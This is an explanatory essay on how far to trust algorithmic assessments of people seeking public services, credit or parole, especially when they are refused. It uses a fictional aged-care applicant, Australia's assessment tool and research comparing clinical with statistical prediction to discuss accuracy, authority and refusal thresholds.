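# How far to trust a model's assessment of a person who seeks a service, especially when the answer is no

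## Assessments, adverse decisions and degrees of automation

Public agencies, insurers, lenders and charities have to judge whether the people who come to them qualify, how much help they need or how likely they are to repay. A computer model now often makes part of that judgement, and sometimes all of it. Here a *model* is any computer procedure that turns information about a person into an assessment, from language models to points tables written by officials. *Clients* are the people it assesses, whether they seek a pension, a hospital bed, an insurance policy or a loan. Disputes over such models are sharpest when clients get less than they asked for, or nothing, and they tend to confuse how well the model judges people with whether it should make the final decision.

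A fictional example shows the difference between the two. Joan Pardoe is 82, lives alone, and has heart failure and a poor memory. After a fall, she applies to a public agency for paid help at home. The agency sends an experienced nurse, who spends an hour and a half with her and fills in an assessment form. Mrs Pardoe is proud and says she manages the shower and her meals, and the nurse records this. The nurse also notices two burnt pans in the sink and a week of untouched pills. The form has no field for these, so she adds them as a comment. The agency's model turns the entries into one of eight funding levels and returns level 3, which pays for about four hours of help a week. The nurse thinks Mrs Pardoe needs level 5, about nine hours.

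### Evidence and authority

Trusting the model can mean giving its output weight as evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model returns level 3 for 70 of every 100 clients who need level 3, and for 10 of every 100 who need level 5. A level-3 result is seven times as likely for a client who needs level 3 as for one who needs level 5. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the nurse should multiply her odds in favour of level 3 by seven. If she thought level 5 was four times as likely as level 3 before seeing the result, her odds should now be 7 to 4 in favour of level 3. Her probability for level 3 rises from 20% to about 64%, a large shift, so she would be ignoring good evidence if she disregarded the result.

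But the factor of seven holds for clients in general, and Mrs Pardoe belongs to a narrower group, people who tell a stranger that they cope when they don't. The model receives only their answers. Suppose that, in this group, it returns level 3 for 60 of every 100 people who need level 5 and for 70 of every 100 who need level 3. The result then barely separates the two, and the nurse should stay about 77% confident that Mrs Pardoe needs level 5. How much weight to give the model's output therefore depends on what else the person receiving it knows.

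Trusting the model can also mean giving it authority, so that its output settles what Mrs Pardoe receives. Authority comes from a statute, a regulation or a manager, and it need not depend on accuracy. One agency could run an excellent model and still let the nurse set whatever level she likes after reading the result, while another could let a points table that nobody has ever checked against real need fix the level for good. A minimum age is the extreme case, because a rule that gives nothing to anyone under 65 decides thousands of applications but carries almost no information about whether a particular man of 64 can wash himself. Accuracy is one argument for giving a model or rule authority, along with speed, cost and equal treatment, but the harm from a mistake can outweigh all of them.

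Mrs Pardoe's case has a close real counterpart in Australia. Since November 2025, assessors there have used an Integrated Assessment Tool in interviews with older people who seek government-subsidised care. According to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, the assessor enters information about mobility, cognition, daily living and wider circumstances, the tool converts the entries into scores, and rules then sort the person into one of eight funding classifications. HelloCare (2025), an aged-care news site, reported that official guidance of May 2025 let assessors accept or adjust the result. According to Lauren Liao, who writes for an aged-care directory, assessors lost that power before the tool went live. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate inquiry heard the decision to remove it was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. If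 so, the government had already decided to remove the power when the guidance came out.

Removing the override gave the scores more authority but did not in itself change how good they were as evidence. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal administration, found that the health department had run the system unreasonably. He recommended a law to let assessors substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate. He did not test whether the results were correct or how often they were wrong, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). That limits what anyone can conclude about the tool's accuracy, but much of his case concerned the scores' authority and did not depend on an error rate.

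In reply, the department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 completed assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Even flawless trials would not settle whether an assessor should have to accept a result that she has good reason to think is wrong for the person she is assessing.

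### Three kinds of model

The Australian tool applies written rules. The national audit office, ANAO, calls it a rules-based algorithm, and the department insists that it is not artificial intelligence. In such a model, officials choose the questions, the points for each answer and the total needed for each level. Mrs Pardoe might score 21 points when level 5 starts at 30. Anyone with the full rules can redo the sum by hand and find the answer that lost her the nine hours.

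That advantage exists only if people outside the agency can get the rules. Without them, even simple arithmetic can be as opaque to a client as a neural network. The Australian department published information about its classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, eleven months after launch. The Ombudsman, who described the tool as a "technological black box", said it was not yet clear that outside experts could reproduce its results.

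Written rules also make it harder to say when a result is wrong. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the Australian classification process. Where a regulation adopts a points table in this way, any result that follows from the table and true entries is legally correct. Mrs Pardoe's level 3 could be lawful and still be a bad estimate of the help she needs. Whether a decision is a *wrongful refusal*, meaning an adverse decision about a client who was entitled to the service, can therefore depend on whether one measures entitlement by the rule's text or by its purpose.

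Statistical models take their weights from past cases. An analyst picks an outcome to predict, for instance whether a client moves into a nursing home within a year, and fits a formula to the records of people whose outcome the agency already knows. For Mrs Pardoe the result might be 14%, meaning that about one in seven people with records like hers moved within the year. The figure describes a group, and the outcome is only a stand-in for need. Some clients who needed a nursing home never found a place in one, and they are counted as having coped. Somebody must also set a rule for turning the probability into a decision. Starting level 5 at 20%, for example, is a choice about money and risk that data alone cannot settle.

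A language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, can process the whole case file: the nurse's comments, the hospital's discharge letter and an email from Mrs Pardoe's daughter. The burnt pans can affect its assessment even though no official anticipated them when designing the form. This flexibility also makes the assessment harder to predict and check. The result may change with the wording of the nurse's notes, or from one run to the next, and the explanation the model generates may not match what produced the result. Agencies can also combine different kinds of system. If a language model extracts the facts and written rules turn them into a level, a result based on a misread fact looks like the plain application of a rule.

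### What counts as an adverse decision

An *adverse decision* refuses, reduces, delays or withdraws what the client seeks, or singles the client out for investigation. Two bodies of law set the boundary differently.

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an *adverse action* is a denial or revocation of credit, a change in the terms of an existing credit arrangement, or a refusal to lend in substantially the amount or on substantially the terms that the applicant requested. Regulation B, which implements the Act, makes an exception for counter-offers that the applicant accepts, such as a smaller loan. The definition depends only on the outcome, so it applies whether a clerk or a computer made the decision. An adverse action entitles the applicant to notice.

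Australia's test starts from the software. The federal Privacy Act requires government agencies, businesses with a turnover above A$3 million and some smaller ones to disclose certain automated decisions from 10 December 2026. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator, sets out three conditions in OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026):

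- A computer program that the organisation has put to work, itself or through a contractor, either takes a decision or does something "substantially and directly related" to it.
- The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect an individual's rights or interests.
- The program uses personal information about that individual.

All three kinds of model qualify as computer programs. A spreadsheet formula that ranks clients for health and aged-care services also qualifies, according to *When The Machine Decides* (2026), the law firm Piper Alderman's account of the regulator's final guidance. Good and bad effects both count, so Mrs Pardoe's funding level would fall under the test whether it was 3 or 8. "Significantly" means more than trivially, and it depends on the person. Two hours of help a week may matter little to a fit man of 66 but determine whether Mrs Pardoe eats a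 hot meal.

The Australian test therefore covers many more decisions than the American one but gives the individual much less. An organisation that meets the three conditions must describe in its privacy policy the kinds of personal information its programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds to which they contribute substantially and directly. Mrs Pardoe could learn from such a policy that software uses health information to set funding levels, but not why she got level 3. OAIC notes that the obligation brings no right to contest a decision or request information, and no duty to notify anyone. The state of Western Australia went further from 1 July 2026 by requiring the bodies under its law to notify people of significant automated decisions, explain on request how they use the automation, and let people request human intervention.

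Many agencies do not disclose, even in general terms, whether they automate decisions. In October 2025, OAIC reviewed 23 federal agencies with statutory authority to automate decisions and found that 17% disclosed in their published information that they did so. For 74%, it could not establish from public sources whether they used automation.

### Hard cases

Australia uses a second algorithm, besides the one for funding, to put people into priority categories for home support. Suppose Mrs Pardoe gets level 5 after all, but with a low priority. She hasn't been refused, but she still has no help at home. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile*, a French article on the Ombudsman's findings, mentions a family's complaint that their mother, who had a progressive neurological illness and high needs, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. One complaint doesn't show how common such waits are, but it shows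 how a place in a queue can have the same effect as a refusal, because a person with such an illness may need far more than home help by the time her turn comes.

A lower place in a queue is therefore adverse. Carroll & O'Dea's *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?* (2026) reports that the regulator's examples of decisions within the Australian test also include prioritising health or disability services. Moving one client up moves somebody else down, so no ranking can be favourable to everyone in it.

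Delay is harder to classify because much of it doesn't come from a decision about a particular person. In October 2025 about 113,150 Australians were waiting for an aged-care assessment, and ANAO put the average wait, outside hospitals, at 53.5 days. A backlog like that harms Mrs Pardoe before any model has processed her information, but it is not an adverse decision in the sense used here. If the software pulls her file out for a manual check, and the check adds six weeks, then a person or the software has decided to make *her* wait. *Referral*, the sending of a case from the model to a person, is often a safeguard, but it makes the client wait longer.

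Suppose the software compares Mrs Pardoe's application with her tax record, finds a mismatch in her address and marks the file as possible fraud. If the agency opens an investigation because of the mark, she has to find documents and answer accusations, perhaps with her payments on hold. The definition therefore counts opening the investigation as an adverse decision, even if no investigator later stops her care. A mark that nobody acts on is only evidence. Under Australia's test, the outcome would depend on how far the investigator relied on the software and how much the investigation affected her.

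Mrs Pardoe's case is one of a smaller grant, but it is hard to say what the grant is smaller than, because she asked for help without naming a level, whereas a borrower asks for a set amount, such as $20,000. If the standard were the top of the scale, every level below 8 would be a partial refusal, which seems too much. If it were only what the client demanded, clients who don't know that they can ask for more would never receive an adverse decision. A workable standard is the need that the client, or someone who knows her case, has put before the agency. The nurse has put forward level 5, so a decision to grant level 3 is also a refusal.

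The American exception for accepted counter-offers would fit badly here. A borrower who dislikes the smaller loan can try another bank, but Mrs Pardoe will accept four hours because she needs somebody on Monday. Her acceptance is therefore weak evidence that four hours are enough.

### Five degrees of automation

A model's authority depends on where in the process a person can still change the result. Engineers who study pilots and other operators have worked on this for decades. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. For decisions about clients, a single scale of five degrees is easier to use.

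| Degree | What the software does | Mrs Pardoe's application |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering facts | Fetches and sorts information | Her age, diagnoses and hospital stays appear on the form before the visit. The nurse judges the rest and sets level 5. |
| Scoring | Turns the facts into a score or a summary | The nurse sees 21 points, with no level attached. She weighs them against the pans and the pills and sets level 5. |
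| Recommending | Proposes a decision | The screen shows level 3. Nothing happens until the nurse confirms it or enters another level. She enters 5. |
| Deciding subject to override | Makes a decision that stands unless a person changes it | Level 3 takes effect after seven days. The nurse can replace it if she acts in time and records a reason. |
| Deciding without review | Makes a decision that no person examines before it takes effect | Mrs Pardoe receives level 3. The nurse's disagreement stays in the comment field. |

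A model that recommends differs from one that decides subject to override only in what happens when the nurse does nothing. If the nurse never reads the model's output, Mrs Pardoe has no decision when the model only recommends, but gets level 3 when it decides. This difference may not matter in a quiet week, but it probably determines the outcome when the nurse has forty files open.

The official degree of automation can also differ from the real one. If the nurse's manager questions every departure from the screen's recommendation, that recommendation is almost a decision. The Australian regulator's guidance allows for this. According to Piper Alderman, the relevant factors include how heavily people rely on the output, whether they can override it, and how likely they are to do so. Having a person look at the result is not enough to take the decision outside the disclosure rule. The same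 difficulty arises over the meaning of "solely" in European law, which puts special limits on solely automated decisions.

A single scale loses the distinction Parasuraman and colleagues kept between automating the gathering of facts and automating the decision. The Australian tool automates little of the fact-gathering, which a trained assessor does in person, but nearly all of the choice of funding level. It belongs at the bottom of the table on the five-degree scale, though someone watching the interview would not guess that. At the Senate inquiry, Senator David Pocock asked the department what assessors are for if they cannot override the algorithm and their qualitative observations do not count.

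Accounts differ on whether assessors can ever override the tool. Healthed reports that they may override its classification in a small set of pre-defined circumstances, but according to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman found that current law gives them no authority to replace the system's decisions. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. If that review comes only after the funding level has taken effect, clients will be able to challenge the decision, but the decision itself will be as automated as before.

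## How accurate a model's assessment of a person can be

Psychologists have spent almost a century comparing two ways of judging people. In *clinical* prediction, a doctor, counsellor or parole officer uses their own judgment to weigh the facts about a person. In *statistical* or mechanical prediction, a fixed procedure combines the facts, such as an equation, a table or a simple count. The comparison covers only how the facts are combined, so a nurse may collect them in both cases, as Mrs Pardoe's did.

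### Clinical and statistical prediction

The earliest comparison of formal and informal prediction that Grove and Meehl found dates from 1928 (*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, 1996). The sociologist Ernest Burgess took the records of 3,000 parolees in Illinois and counted how many of 21 factors, such as age, offence and sentence, were in each man's favour. Three prison psychiatrists also predicted how parole would turn out. They did slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizeable share of cases undecided. A parole board turns down the men it expects to fail, so the psychiatrists were weakest at the predictions that would have supported a refusal.

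Later studies gave the human judges more information. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades with those of an equation that used two numbers, an aptitude score and a school record. The counsellors had both numbers, several more test results, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. Their predictions were as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

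Wittman's 1941 study is closer to Mrs Pardoe's situation. It tested a 30-item scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock treatment, and many of the items were psychiatrists' own impressions of the patient. The scale correctly predicted 90% of the remissions and 85% of the cases without improvement, while the psychiatric staff correctly predicted 52% and 49%. So the doctors' impressions held useful information, and adding them up by a fixed rule gave more accurate predictions than discussing them in a staff conference. By the same reasoning, the burnt pans in Mrs Pardoe's sink are no argument against formulas in general, because an agency could add a field for them to its form.

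Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist, gathered about 20 such studies in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians in all of them, after a later critic corrected the figures in one study that Meehl had scored for the clinicians. In 2000, Grove and four colleagues published a larger review, covering 617 comparisons from 136 studies of health and human behaviour. They counted a study for one side only if the gap in accuracy was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. On that basis, 64 studies favoured the mechanical method, 8 favoured the clinicians and 64 were roughly level.

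In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula had and more, and in none did they have less. Their training and experience made little difference. The eight studies in which the clinicians were more accurate had no obvious feature in common, so Grove and Meehl attributed those results to chance and the clinicians' extra information. The formulas' average advantage was modest, though, at about 10% according to a Palo Alto University review of violence-assessment tools.

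*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 2006) covers only predictions by mental-health practitioners, so it is closer to the work of people who assess clients for a living. It draws 92 effect sizes from 67 studies spanning 56 years. In the most stringent group of 48 effect sizes, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than practitioners. The gap varied with the kind of prediction, the setting, the formula and the information available, and the paper also describes conditions in which counsellors can rely on their own judgement. Both reviews draw on much the same decades of research, so they are not independent confirmations of each other.

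In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout generalize from this record that statistical rules predict social outcomes at least as reliably as experts given the same evidence, and typically more reliably. The condition of equal evidence matters a great deal when an assessor has seen the client's kitchen and the model has received only a form.

### Newer comparisons

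Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined the systematic reviews that people cite to show that structured assessments of offenders beat unstructured ones. Two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious flaws. Many used a legal or administrative decision in place of anyone's judgement of risk. Such decisions are a poor substitute, since a judge may release a man she thinks is dangerous because the law gives her no ground to hold him.

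*Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2025), by the same group, pools 31 studies that tested tools and people directly against each other, with 45,673 judgements of risk in all. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better, even after the analysts allowed for weak studies. This better evidence supports the old conclusion, at least for offenders.

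In medicine, by contrast, clinicians seem to forecast about as well as models. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reviewed 41 studies that compared the two in forecasting the course of an illness. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that the model or clinician gave a higher risk to a patient who later had the outcome than to one who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The median AUC was 0.73 for models and 0.71 for clinicians. Of 124 comparisons, 58 showed no significant difference, 31 favoured the models and 35 favoured the clinicians.

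Models did have better *calibration*. When predictions are well calibrated, about 14% of the patients given a 14% risk have the outcome. Only four studies compared calibration, and 39 of all 41 studies had a high risk of bias, so neither finding is firm. Still, the review shows that the lopsided 1996 result does not automatically hold for every profession. A doctor at the bedside may see more that the formula lacks than a parole psychiatrist does, although the clinicians in Grove and Meehl's review also had extra information and mostly failed to benefit from it.

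*Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* (2024) found another near tie, in a treatment trial for self-injury. Clinicians and a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, predicted which patients would stop injuring themselves. The model was right for 67% of patients and the clinicians for 63%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a group of about 130. Predicting that everyone would stop would have been right for 49%. Adding the clinicians' predictions to the model's inputs did not improve its predictions.

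None of these studies covers benefits officers with heavy caseloads. Such officers may well do worse than the doctors and therapists, who at least knew their patients, and that would strengthen the case for models. The results also come from formulas that somebody had checked against outcomes. An agency that writes its own points table without such a check can take some comfort from work Grove and Meehl cite, in which equal weights, and even randomly scrambled ones, predicted remarkably well. But that helps only if the table has the right items and the agency knows what it wants them to predict.

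### The broken leg

Meehl himself described the best-known exception. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stay with the equation, even if it had an excellent record, because it doesn't take broken legs into account and the professor almost certainly won't go.

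Corrections by people who know the client, which the example seems to justify, can raise or lower accuracy depending on how often people make them. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no assessments right. An assessor changes five of its results after finding something as plain as a broken leg. Four of the five were wrong, so she corrects four errors and introduces one, and the total rises to 83. She then changes 25 more because the clients seemed better or worse off than their scores suggested. The model had 17 of these right, so she corrects eight errors and introduces 17, and the total falls to 74, compared with 80 for the model alone.

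In that second batch, the model was wrong in 8 of 25 cases, or 32%, against 20% overall, so she could spot doubtful results better than chance. That wasn't enough to improve accuracy, because overriding a yes-or-no assessment helps only if the model is wrong in more than half of the cases the assessor changes. With eight funding levels, both she and the model can be wrong, so the test is whether she is right more often than the model in those cases. Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians left to themselves find too many exceptions. Later experiments have examined this pattern in people using scores.

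Telling assessors to override only when they are sure may not help. In the self-injury trial, the clinicians' confidence had no detectable relation to their accuracy, and they did not improve as they treated more patients. The trial was small, so it could have missed a weak relation. A better test is whether the assessor can name a specific fact that another person could check, that has an obvious effect on the outcome, and that the model clearly leaves out. A broken leg meets all three conditions when an equation predicts whether someone will go to the cinema. A feeling that a client is "not coping" meets none of them, though it may be right.

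Mrs Pardoe's untouched pills come fairly close to a broken-leg case, since another person could count them and the form leaves them out. The burnt pans are a weaker case, since people with good memories burn pans too. If nurses keep finding such things, they are no longer rare exceptions, and the agency should record them routinely and test whether they improve the formula.

### Limits on predicting lives

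A model can predict better than a person and still predict poorly. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik and colleagues, 2020) describes the largest test of how well anyone can forecast ordinary lives, the Fragile Families Challenge. It used a long-running American study that had followed children from birth and repeatedly interviewed their parents. The organisers gave researchers nearly 13,000 variables on each of about 4,200 families, covering the period up to the child's ninth year, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family had been evicted, its material hardship, and whether the main carer had been laid off or had taken job training.

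The teams saw the true outcomes for only half of the families. The organisers held back the rest for scoring, so that nobody could succeed by fitting a model to the answers. They scored each of the 160 valid entries with a version of R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the model) ÷ (sum of squared errors from guessing the average for everyone)

An R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than giving every family the average, and 1 means they are perfect. The best entries reached about 0.2 for material hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because R² is based on squared errors, even these low scores overstate how much the models reduce the typical error. At 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than with the average, since the square root of 0.8 is about 0.89. At 0.05, it is about 2.5% smaller.

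For comparison, the organisers ran a simple regression with four predictors chosen by a specialist. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the time of the birth. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. The best machine-learning entries were only slightly more accurate than this regression. The entries' predictions were also closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and they tended to be wrong about the same families.

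This suggests that the data limit accuracy more than the choice of algorithm does. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg and colleagues followed up with long interviews of 40 of the families. They divided the error into *learning error* and *irreducible error*. Learning error arises when a model has too few cases, or the wrong form, to find the pattern in its data, and better methods or more families can reduce it. Irreducible error remains even for a perfect learner with the same variables. Some of it comes from things the survey measured badly or left out, and the rest comes from events that happened after the survey at age nine, such as a death or a new job.

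The Challenge closed in 2017, so its entries are weak direct evidence about current systems. *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens et al., 2023) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on health and employment registers covering the population of Denmark. It predicted early death better than older methods did. Richer records and newer models can therefore raise the limit on accuracy. A language model might recover from case files some of what the Fragile Families survey missed. But those files could not include next year's redundancy or stroke, and most agencies hold much less complete records than a national register.

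Some assessments are about a person's present needs rather than their future. Whether Mrs Pardoe can shower alone is a fact about this week, and a second visit could settle it. When a model gets a present need like this wrong, somebody can usually find out. A forecast of whether a family will face eviction in six years is harder, because the answer depends on much that hasn't happened yet. The limits on prediction therefore matter most for models used to refuse people because of what they may do later, such as default, drop out or offend.

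### Predicting the wrong thing well

Even an accurate forecast can mislead if it forecasts the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan, describes a large example. American hospitals and insurers used a commercial model to choose patients for a programme of extra help with complex illnesses, including more attention from nurses and easier appointments. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile.

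The model predicted how much each patient's care would cost over the coming year, and it did so about equally well for Black and White patients. At the same score, the two groups went on to cost about the same, but Black patients were sicker. Around the 97th percentile, they had about 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. The hospital system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so the model gave them lower scores. By the study's calculation, treating equally ill patients alike in selection would have raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

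Checking the model's predictions against actual spending would have revealed little wrong. The fault was in using spending as a measure of need, and the researchers found it only because they also had laboratory results and diagnoses. When they and the manufacturer changed the target to a combination of health and cost, the disparity fell by 84%.

A model trained on health spending would underestimate the needs of anyone who needs care and doesn't get it. Mrs Pardoe seldom calls the doctor and tells visitors that she is fine, so the health service spends little on her. The model would therefore score her as healthy. That low score would keep spending on her low, and the spending record would become part of the next model's training data.

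### The case against predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan make a general argument from problems like these. They define *predictive optimization* as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and then making decisions about that person based on the prediction. This definition excludes points tables written by officials, such as the Australian funding tool. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages for uses of the method and selected eight consequential ones. They conclude that the same seven objections apply to all eight, and that such systems fail by the standards of accuracy, fairness and efficiency that their developers claim for them.

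An accurate prediction can still lead to a bad decision, because a risk score estimates what happens to people under the treatment that people like them usually got. Caruana and colleagues described an example in 2015, in which a model trained on pneumonia patients had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthmatics in the data died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Sending them home because of their low scores would have killed some of them.

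Grove and Meehl answered an early form of this objection by arguing that anyone who chooses an intervention already relies on a prediction that it will improve the odds, so clinicians can't escape prediction by saying that they want to change behaviour. That is true, but choosing an intervention takes two predictions, one with the intervention and one without, and a single risk score supplies only one. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo et al., 2023) shows the practical consequence. The state's early-warning system ranked pupils well by their risk of not graduating, but the researchers could not show that it had raised graduation rates.

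The objection about targets, which generalizes Obermeyer's case, is that institutions seldom have data on what they really care about. The repaired health model shows that a better target sometimes exists, and what it takes to find one. Child-protection agencies want to know whether a child is safe, but their records contain reports, investigations and removals, which depend partly on whom neighbours and officials chose to watch.

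Wang and colleagues also object that the people a model was trained on often differ from those it will assess. Grove and Meehl's reply to clinicians who feared using formulas developed elsewhere is reasonable here. If a formula beats clinicians by 20% in several places, a loss of 10% in a new place still leaves it ahead, and the new clinic can check by having a clerk tally hits and misses over a few hundred cases. But the clerk can count only wrongful approvals, not wrongful refusals, because a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and an agency that denies home care may never hear how the client managed.

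The Fragile Families result is evidence that social outcomes are hard to predict. A defender of predictive models can answer that people predict no better, and that even a weak ranking helps if an agency must choose whom to visit first. This defense works for visits, but it is weaker when a person loses something because of a model's error.

The authors think developers cannot fix differences in error between groups by adjusting the algorithm, because the differences come from unequal lives and unequal records. The 84% reduction in the health case is evidence against the strong version of this claim. However, much of that reduction came from changing what the model predicted, and most disputes over unequal error rates don't involve a mistake that is so easy to correct.

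The last two objections concern how clients respond. People need a way to challenge decisions about them, and a forecast is hard to challenge because nobody can disprove it when it is made. Building a proper appeal route also reduces the savings that justified the software. Clients can still dispute wrong inputs, which partly answers this objection. Clients may also learn what raises a score and change that without changing the outcome the score is meant to predict. For example, a borrower can open and pay off a small loan to look reliable. Human assessors face the same problem, since people can be coached for interviews, but an assessor can ask an unexpected question.

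How far the argument applies depends on what the models are compared with, since several of the objections apply just as well to caseworkers, who also make forecasts from partial records of an unequal world, usually without tracking how often they are right. And because the authors chose their eight cases for their consequences, the cases can't show that every use of prediction fails. The authors put the burden of proof on the developer, which seems right for a refusal, where a mistake harms the client and the agency may never learn of it. That would be too much to demand of a model used only to choose who gets an extra phone call.

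### From better on average to accurate enough to refuse

A model that is more accurate than caseworkers may still not be accurate enough to refuse a client, although supporters of automation often assume it is. In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 applicants are entitled to a benefit and 200 are not.

| | Caseworkers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 800 | 850 |
| Entitled clients refused | 80 | 120 |
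| Clients without entitlement approved | 120 | 30 |
| Share of refusals that are wrong | 80 of 160 (50%) | 120 of 290 (41%) |

The model makes fewer mistakes, and each of its refusals is more likely to be right. But it refuses so many more people that it turns away 40 more who were entitled to the benefit. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference because it counts wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals equally.

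A model and human assessors may also differ in measured accuracy only because one is more cautious than the other. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) argues that the differences between doctors and diagnostic formulas probably came from where each drew the line for calling a patient ill, and that which method is better depends on the benefits and harms that follow. If the model's cut-off in the table were moved, the model might refuse fewer entitled clients than the caseworkers do while keeping part of its advantage elsewhere, but accuracy studies cannot determine where the cut-off should be.

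Real tools can be better than people and still be wrong in most of their adverse results. National Elf Service's *Risk assessment tools do not accurately predict the risk of repeat offending* reports on a BMJ review by Seena Fazel's team of violence, sexual and criminal risk tools, which covered 24,827 people in 13 countries. Over an average of 50 months, 24% of them offended. Low-risk ratings were right 91% of the time. High-risk ratings were right much less often, and Palo Alto University gives a figure of 41% for violence tools. So out of every 100 people whom those tools rated likely to be violent, 59 had no recorded violence afterwards. Some of the 59 may have committed undetected offences, but the rating would be reliable only if many of them had.

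These tools are the same kind that beat unstructured judgement in the 2025 meta-analysis. The two findings are compatible. The meta-analysis shows that a tool ranks people better than an assessor who goes by impression, but it doesn't show how often a high-risk label is correct. That depends on the cut-off and on how common violence is among those assessed. When most people will never be violent, even a fairly good model produces many false alarms.

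A model that is accurate on average can also be wrong about a particular client. Grove and Meehl argue that statistics still apply to individuals, and they give a good example. A patient facing surgery wants to know how many people have died during the operation, and a doctor who answered "but you are unique" would be dodging the question. They also concede a difficulty that statisticians call the *reference-class problem*, which is that every client belongs to many groups and the probability changes with the group. For this reason, Mrs Pardoe's level-3 result was weak evidence about someone who denies needing help, even though it was good evidence about clients in general.

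The agency's alternatives also matter. If a hospital has one bed and two patients, it must turn one away, and it should use whichever method ranks them better, even if neither method is good. A pension office, by contrast, doesn't have to reject one applicant to pay another, and when it is unsure it can ask for a document or make a call. Even if the model is slightly more accurate than the caseworkers, the office still has to ask whether either is accurate enough to act on without finding out more.

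Many services fall between the bed and the pension, with budgets that can grow a little. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) examines such a case using data on long-term unemployment in Germany. It compares improving the predictions with giving the agency the capacity to reach more people, and finds that extra capacity is often the better way to find those in most need. For Mrs Pardoe, extra capacity might mean twenty minutes on the telephone with her daughter and her pharmacist. The agency would learn more about the untouched pills from those calls than from a more accurate model working from the same form.

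## When a wrongful refusal costs more than a wrongful approval

Calling Mrs Pardoe's daughter takes an official's time and makes Mrs Pardoe wait, and an agency can't make such a call for every client. Whether it is worth making depends on how likely the model is to be wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. In the invented example of 1,000 applicants above, the model made fewer mistakes than the caseworkers (150 against 200) but more wrongful refusals (120 against 80). If a wrongful refusal does nine times as much harm as a wrongful approval, the model's mistakes do 1,110 units of harm and the caseworkers' do 840. The totals are equal when a wrongful refusal does 2.25 times as much harm.

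### The refusal threshold

Decision theory turns this comparison into a rule for a single client. Let p be the probability that she is ineligible, a the cost of a wrongful refusal and b the cost of a wrongful approval. Refusing her is a mistake only if she is eligible, so its expected cost is (1 − p)a. Approving her is a mistake only if she is ineligible, so its expected cost is pb. Refusal has the lower expected cost when

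(1 − p)a < pb, that is, when p > a/(a + b).

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the agency should refuse whenever p, the probability that the client is ineligible, is above 0.5. If a wrongful refusal does nine times as much harm as a wrongful approval (a = 9, b = 1), the agency should refuse only when p is above 0.9. It will then approve many people who are probably ineligible, but this does less harm than refusing them. Suppose 100 clients each have an 80% chance of being ineligible. Refusing them all wrongs about 20 entitled people, for a total harm of 180. Approving them all lets through about 80 ineligible people, which is four times as many mistakes but a total harm of only 80.

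Only the ratio of a to b matters, so they can be measured in any common unit. The formula can also be used to find the ratio implied by an existing cut-off. An agency that refuses everyone above a probability t is treating a wrongful refusal as t/(1 − t) times as bad as a wrongful approval. With a cut-off of 0.6, that is 1.5 times, even if nobody at the agency has ever discussed the ratio. A developer who tunes a model to make the fewest total mistakes is treating the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, which is a ratio of 1.

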